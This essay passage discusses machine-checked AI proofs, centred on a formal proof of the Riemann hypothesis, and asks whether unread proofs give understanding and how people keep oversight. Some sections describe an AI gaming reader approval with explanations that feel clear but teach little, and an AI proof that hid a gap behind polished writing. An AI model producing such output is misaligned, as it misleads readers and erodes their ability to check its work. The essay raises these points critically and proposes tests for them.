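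The AlphaZero study suggests a more direct method, which is to reward explanations that help a reader solve new problems. In training, the reader could be a weaker AI model. It would attempt some problems after reading only the proof and others after reading the explanation, and the explaining system would be rewarded according to how much better the reader did with the explanation. Someone else would have to choose the problems and hide them from the explaining system, which could otherwise put the answers in its explanation.

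Testing explanations on an AI student saves people's time, but the AI may not learn the way people do. Two AI models could come to rely on a style of writing that helps them but nobody else. All 13 concepts in the chess study had already passed a test with an AI student, but the grandmasters improved on only eight. Developers could therefore use AI students to discard bad explanations before testing the rest on people.

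### How to catch a false feeling of understanding

A system that learns to please readers might produce explanations that feel clear but teach little. For the two-squares theorem, it could write: "The middle terms cancel because they have opposite signs, which reflects a deeper symmetry between the two squares." The first half is true and the second sounds insightful, but a reader who knows only this can't find the corresponding formula for a² + 2b² or say why three squares are different.

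Idrissi also warns that polished writing can make a gap in a proof harder to notice. In one example from First Proof, a problem about random heat flow, a system claimed to have a complete proof but cited a theorem that was too weak for the central step. The reviewers caught the error but noted that a non-expert would find it hard to spot. Most people who read an AI's explanation of an unfamiliar subject would have the same difficulty.

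Researchers could test for a false feeling of understanding by asking readers how well they understand a proof and then giving them a variation of the problem to solve without AI help. If an explanation raises readers' confidence but not their scores, they have learned less from it than they think. Asking readers to summarize the main idea would be a poor substitute, because players in Brinkmann and colleagues' study often used a strategy without putting it into words.

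Researchers could also give some readers a version with a necessary step removed and see who notices. They could compare polished explanations with ones that mark the difficult steps and describe failed attempts, to find out whether Tao's natural friction helps people learn. The AI-written guides to the Riemann proof would be good material, since number theorists are already using them.

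## Is a result that nobody understands still mathematical knowledge?

According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of professional guidelines, a proof gives people both the highest degree of certainty that its conclusion is true and an understanding of why. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians now have the certainty but not much of the understanding. They disagree about whether to call the result a proof, whether it counts as knowledge, and how much it is worth.

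The disagreement about the word "proof" is the easiest to settle. In 1978, Wolfgang Haken distinguished between a "proof", which is a finite sequence of elementary logical steps, and a "demonstration", which a person reads. Gamburd quotes Haken's remark that a computer could print the proof of the four-colour theorem on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" In Haken's terms, the Riemann hypothesis has a proof but no complete demonstration. It also has a proof under Hilbert's definition, as Nesterov gives it, because that definition doesn't mention readers.

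The word still has practical consequences. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, and its rules require publication, a two-year wait and "general acceptance". Fukui (2026) argues in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that these rules suit a time when nobody could check correctness directly. But a prize committee can change its rules without deciding what mathematicians know or what they should value.

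### Checking a proof without taking anyone's word

De Toffoli and Duede have a deeper objection than one about word choice. They think proofs are special because they give readers a reason to believe a result without relying on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians do trust each other about subjects outside their expertise, but in principle any of them could check the proof alone. This requires that competent people can grasp and share the proof's ideas. Readers who understand a proof can also fill its gaps and repair its small mistakes, which helps explain why ordinary proofs are so convincing even though they are rarely complete.

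Nobody can check 17 million lines of Lean by reading them, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a checker on them. One could object that this only replaces trust in a colleague with trust in a program.

Duede had already answered a version of this objection in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey 2024), which builds on an argument about memory by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Suppose a mathematician remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it in the afternoon. She is relying on the morning's reasoning, and she is entitled to do so unless she has grounds to doubt her memory. She isn't doing an experiment on her brain, and her proof doesn't need a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge thought that a computer can extend a person's reasoning in the same way, as long as the person understands what the computer is doing.

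A language model doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can say what reasoning leads to its answers. Duede and Davey compare relying on such a system to believing a genius who can't explain anything. A good track record justifies some confidence, but they don't count that confidence as mathematical knowledge. A proof checker does meet the condition, because someone who knows the program can say at any moment what it is doing, for example confirming that step 15,435 follows from two earlier steps. Duede and Davey conclude that a checker can give people a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than experiment, even if an opaque machine found the proof and no person could ever read it.

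This is compatible with what De Toffoli and Duede say about proofs. People could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still lack the kind of proof they want. The argument has a limit, because most mathematicians have never studied Lean's kernel and rely on those who have. But they rely on testimony even more when they cite the classification of finite simple groups, since no one person has checked all of it.

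### Is a machine check worth only one bit?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, simplifying and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. Even if the formal statement is right and the checker is flawless, they ask, "So what?" They write that a machine-verified proof transmits "a single bit", verified or not verified. It doesn't show why the argument takes one route rather than another, and a student can't learn a technique from it.

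The value of a checker's one-bit answer depends on the question. A medical test can also return a single bit, and patients care a great deal about it. For the Riemann hypothesis, one bit settled a question that mathematicians had worked on for more than 150 years.

Besides the checker's answer, people get an exact statement, a list of the axioms used and the proof itself. Sernau's team could shorten Alpöge's proof because they had the whole argument to work on. People may later be able to turn an unreadable file into a readable account.

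Failed attempts at formalization can be informative too. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought this very unlikely and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. When Fukui did so, with AI agents doing most of the typing, the last step failed until he stated the claim it needed as a separate assumption. His experience suggests that DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to predict that, for interesting theorems, formal provers will only ever report failure and leave mathematicians no better informed.

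He could then see that his manuscript had never proved that claim. He had shown that a certain polynomial is not the square of another polynomial, but he needed the stronger fact that its values are never squares. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square. Fukui says that he found the gap himself after Lean required him to state the missing claim, and that Lean did not find it as a referee would.

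### How a checked theorem compares with a refereed one

*The Shape of Math to Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician could spend every day checking them and still miss the faulty one. Ten papers a year with formal proofs would be more useful, because others could build on them without worrying about hidden errors.

Refereeing catches fewer errors than outsiders often assume. Fukui recounts that the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky found, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Another of his well-known papers contained a false claim. Voevodsky concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years on machine-checked mathematics.

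*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from one of the best journals. It contains Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020. Seven of the theorems were false as printed because each left out an assumption. For example, one theorem bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is 0 and the probability is above 0.

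Nearly all of these slips are trivial, and the intended theorems are not in doubt. People make similar mistakes in formal statements. After Browning and colleagues had carefully reviewed their own work, an AI audit found mistakes in 11 of their 50 Lean statements. A formal proof is therefore much better evidence than a refereed paper if people agree that its statement is the right one, but the advantage is less clear if they don't.

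*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's Lean-checked counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about algebras built from infinite groups. Four weeks after OpenAI released it in August 2026, people were still arguing about whether the formal result meant what OpenAI said it did. The formal statement takes up 223 lines and includes 22 definitions written specially for it. By contrast, Alpöge proved a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had added to Mathlib and examined well before his proof existed.

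### Using a theorem as a black box

Mathematicians use a theorem as a black box when they rely on its statement without looking at its proof. The many results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" show how much people can prove by relying on a statement alone.

For example, Leonhard Euler collected what he called convenient numbers, which helped him find large primes. A positive whole number is convenient if it does not equal ab + bc + ca for any three different positive whole numbers a, b and c. The number 11 is not convenient, because 11 = 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·1, but 12 is. Euler found 65 convenient numbers, the largest of which is 1,848. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that there are at most two more, and that there are none if the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true. Alpöge and Claude proved that hypothesis, among other theorems, so the list is complete.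 Anyone can draw this conclusion without knowing what a theta lift is.

DeMillo and Lipton play down this kind of gain. They say that nobody systematically removes "if" clauses from mathematics, and that an interesting result conditional on a conjecture stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true. The conditional result does stay valid, but mathematicians need a proof of the hypothesis before they can use Weinberger's theorem to settle whether a 66th convenient number exists.

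A black box can also yield facts that look unrelated to the original theorem. For a whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the divisors of n never add up to more than

H + eᴴ log H

The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32. Anyone can check such cases one at a time, and the hypothesis now guarantees the claim for all of them. Fukui reports that Andrew Sutherland used a separately formalized proof of this equivalence to link Alpöge's theorem to Lagarias's inequality. This link also gives people another way to confirm that the formal statement is right, since the inequality doesn't mention zeros.

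The hypothesis also makes estimates more precise. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an anonymous fact-checking page, notes that the standard estimate is off by 130, while the hypothesis allows an error of about 550. Such a limit is far more useful for much larger numbers, where nobody can count the primes.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may matter less outside mathematics than people expect. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) concludes that it changes "nothing at all" for cryptography. To make an RSA key, which protects data online, a program picks random numbers until it finds enough primes. Programmers can already estimate how long that will take using the prime number theorem, proved in 1896. Near 2¹⁰²⁴, a typical size, about one number in 710 is prime. The Riemann hypothesis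 puts a tighter limit on the error in this estimate, but the extra precision makes no practical difference.

### What the black box leaves out

A statement can leave out useful information that its proof contains. Since 5, 13 and 17 are all sums of two squares, applying the two-squares theorem twice shows that their product, 1,105, is one too. The theorem guarantees only that suitable squares exist, but someone who knows the proof can find them with the formula (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Starting from 65 = 4² + 7² and 17 = 1² + 4², it gives 1,105 = 24² + 23².

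A black box is also no help when a problem needs slightly more than the theorem says. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits and that of 1/17 every 16, the longest cycles possible for those primes, but 1/13 repeats every six digits when it could have taken 12. Emil Artin's 1927 conjecture implies that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, as 7 and 17 do. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming that the Riemann hypothesis also holds for certain larger number systems built using roots of 10.

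Alpöge's theorems don't cover those systems, so Hooley's result remains conditional, unlike Weinberger's. Someone has to extend the method, which means working with the proof. The company Axiom has begun to do this with its AI systems. A person who knows only the statement can't help, judge how far the method is likely to go, or explain why it fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which resembles zeta but has some zeros off the line.

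### A readable library beside an unreadable one

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (spring 2026), the mathematician David Bessis expects formal mathematics to develop in two layers. One is Mathlib, which people can read. The other, which he calls "Mathslop", is a library of results known to be correct although no person has ever understood their proofs.

Bessis agrees with Thurston that mathematics exists to produce human understanding. He thinks people learn mathematics by working with formal symbols until they develop an intuition for what the symbols mean, and that this change in how they think is the real product. For example, one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and building a framework in which it was easy to state. That framework later became part of a 700-page book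 by others.

Mathematicians traditionally earn jobs and prizes by proving theorems, not by inventing definitions. Bessis argues that this worked because solving a famous problem almost always required a new idea, so the solution was good evidence that its author had one. That no longer holds if AI can solve the problem without giving people any new concepts. He imagined a company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, although he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof appeared within months and was more than eight times as long as the one he imagined.

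Despite the name "Mathslop", he accepts that unread proofs may have significant value. He thinks it could be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma containment if this brought fusion power sooner, even if understanding had to wait a century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. So how much it matters that people don't understand a result depends partly on what they want it for. Such a result may be enough for engineers who need a reliable answer, but it gives mathematicians little of what they wanted if they chose the problem hoping to learn from its solution.

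People can also rewrite a proof from the unreadable library, perhaps with AI's help, and add it to the readable one. Bessis expects machines to become good at such rewriting eventually, but thought in the spring that they could hardly do it at all.

### Truth first, understanding later

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* takes a middle position. It divides mathematical truth into a verdict that a statement holds and an insight into why it must. Machines are getting very good at verdicts, but each person has to rebuild the insight for themselves. The essay calls a result that nobody understands "a sealed box". This is too strong if people understand the statement, as the convenient numbers show. But the essay is right that people can't use a theorem without knowing what its assumptions mean and when they hold.

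People who study Alpöge's proof already know that it is correct, so they don't risk spending years on an argument with a fatal gap. Fukui calls the explanation they still need an "understanding debt", because people can apply a method to new problems only if someone understands it. Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a large open collaboration whose goals include producing a readable version.

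Insight can also come before a correct proof. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it is good at the jobs that proofs do for mathematicians.

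Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which DeMillo and Lipton discuss, is a good example. Euler claimed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes. His claim was false as stated, but mathematicians worked out better definitions and learned a great deal in the century of argument that followed.

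The main danger in putting truth first is that understanding may never follow. Mathematicians had spent years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing when the company Math Inc. announced a 200,000-line formalization. Bessis points out that the company got the credit for being first, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned up the code. The collaboration on the Riemann proof suggests that volunteers will work on famous theorems even without that reward, but most other machine-proved results are much less famous.

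### What people would lose if understanding stopped

If people stopped trying to understand new proofs and used every theorem as a black box, they would still have the theorems, and machines could keep supplying more, but they might lose the ability to choose a good direction for research. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warn that "means reshape ends", meaning that what AI does well may start to determine which problems count as important. They want mathematicians to be guided by their own diverse values rather than the commercial interests of AI developers. To reduce dependence on any one company, they recommend open-source tools overseen by the mathematical community.

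The Windows on Theory essay gives another reason to keep people involved in choosing directions. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. Cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation on relativity. Because the benefits of curiosity can take decades to appear, it would be a long time before anyone could tell whether a research community made up of AI systems was choosing as well as people do. This is a good argument against replacing people quickly, though it doesn't show that people choose better.

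Bessis argues that nearly everyone will soon be able to get an AI to solve every mathematical problem they meet in their lives, so the case for teaching mathematics has to rest on how learning it changes the learner. Commelin and colleagues recommend that courses emphasize posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing supposed proofs more than they do now. Researchers need this kind of education too. Collas (2026) describes theorems as a residue that mathematicians leave behind, and says that each generation rebuilds its shared understanding by working through them again. He worries about whether anyone will keep paying for that work.

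The most serious risk would be the loss of human control. Yu and Jia fear that mathematicians could end up rubber-stamping lists of machine proofs that they no longer understand. Something similar happened on a small scale in the dispute over Connes's conjecture. According to Kallel and El Louadi, some people made up their minds by asking language models which side was right.

People don't need to follow every proof to stay in control, but they do need to understand what a machine has proved. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that abstraction will keep AI's findings understandable even if people skip many of the steps, just as nobody now checks by hand that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly. For the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, the statements make up about 0.25% of the Lean code, but they include 218 specially written definitions, and judging these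 takes experts in each subject.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this job completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to judge whether that version was right. An AI could offer a judgement, but people would have to decide whether to trust it. Mathematicians have so far learned to make such judgements largely by studying proofs, so if they stopped trying to understand proofs, they would probably get worse at telling whether a machine had answered the question they asked.
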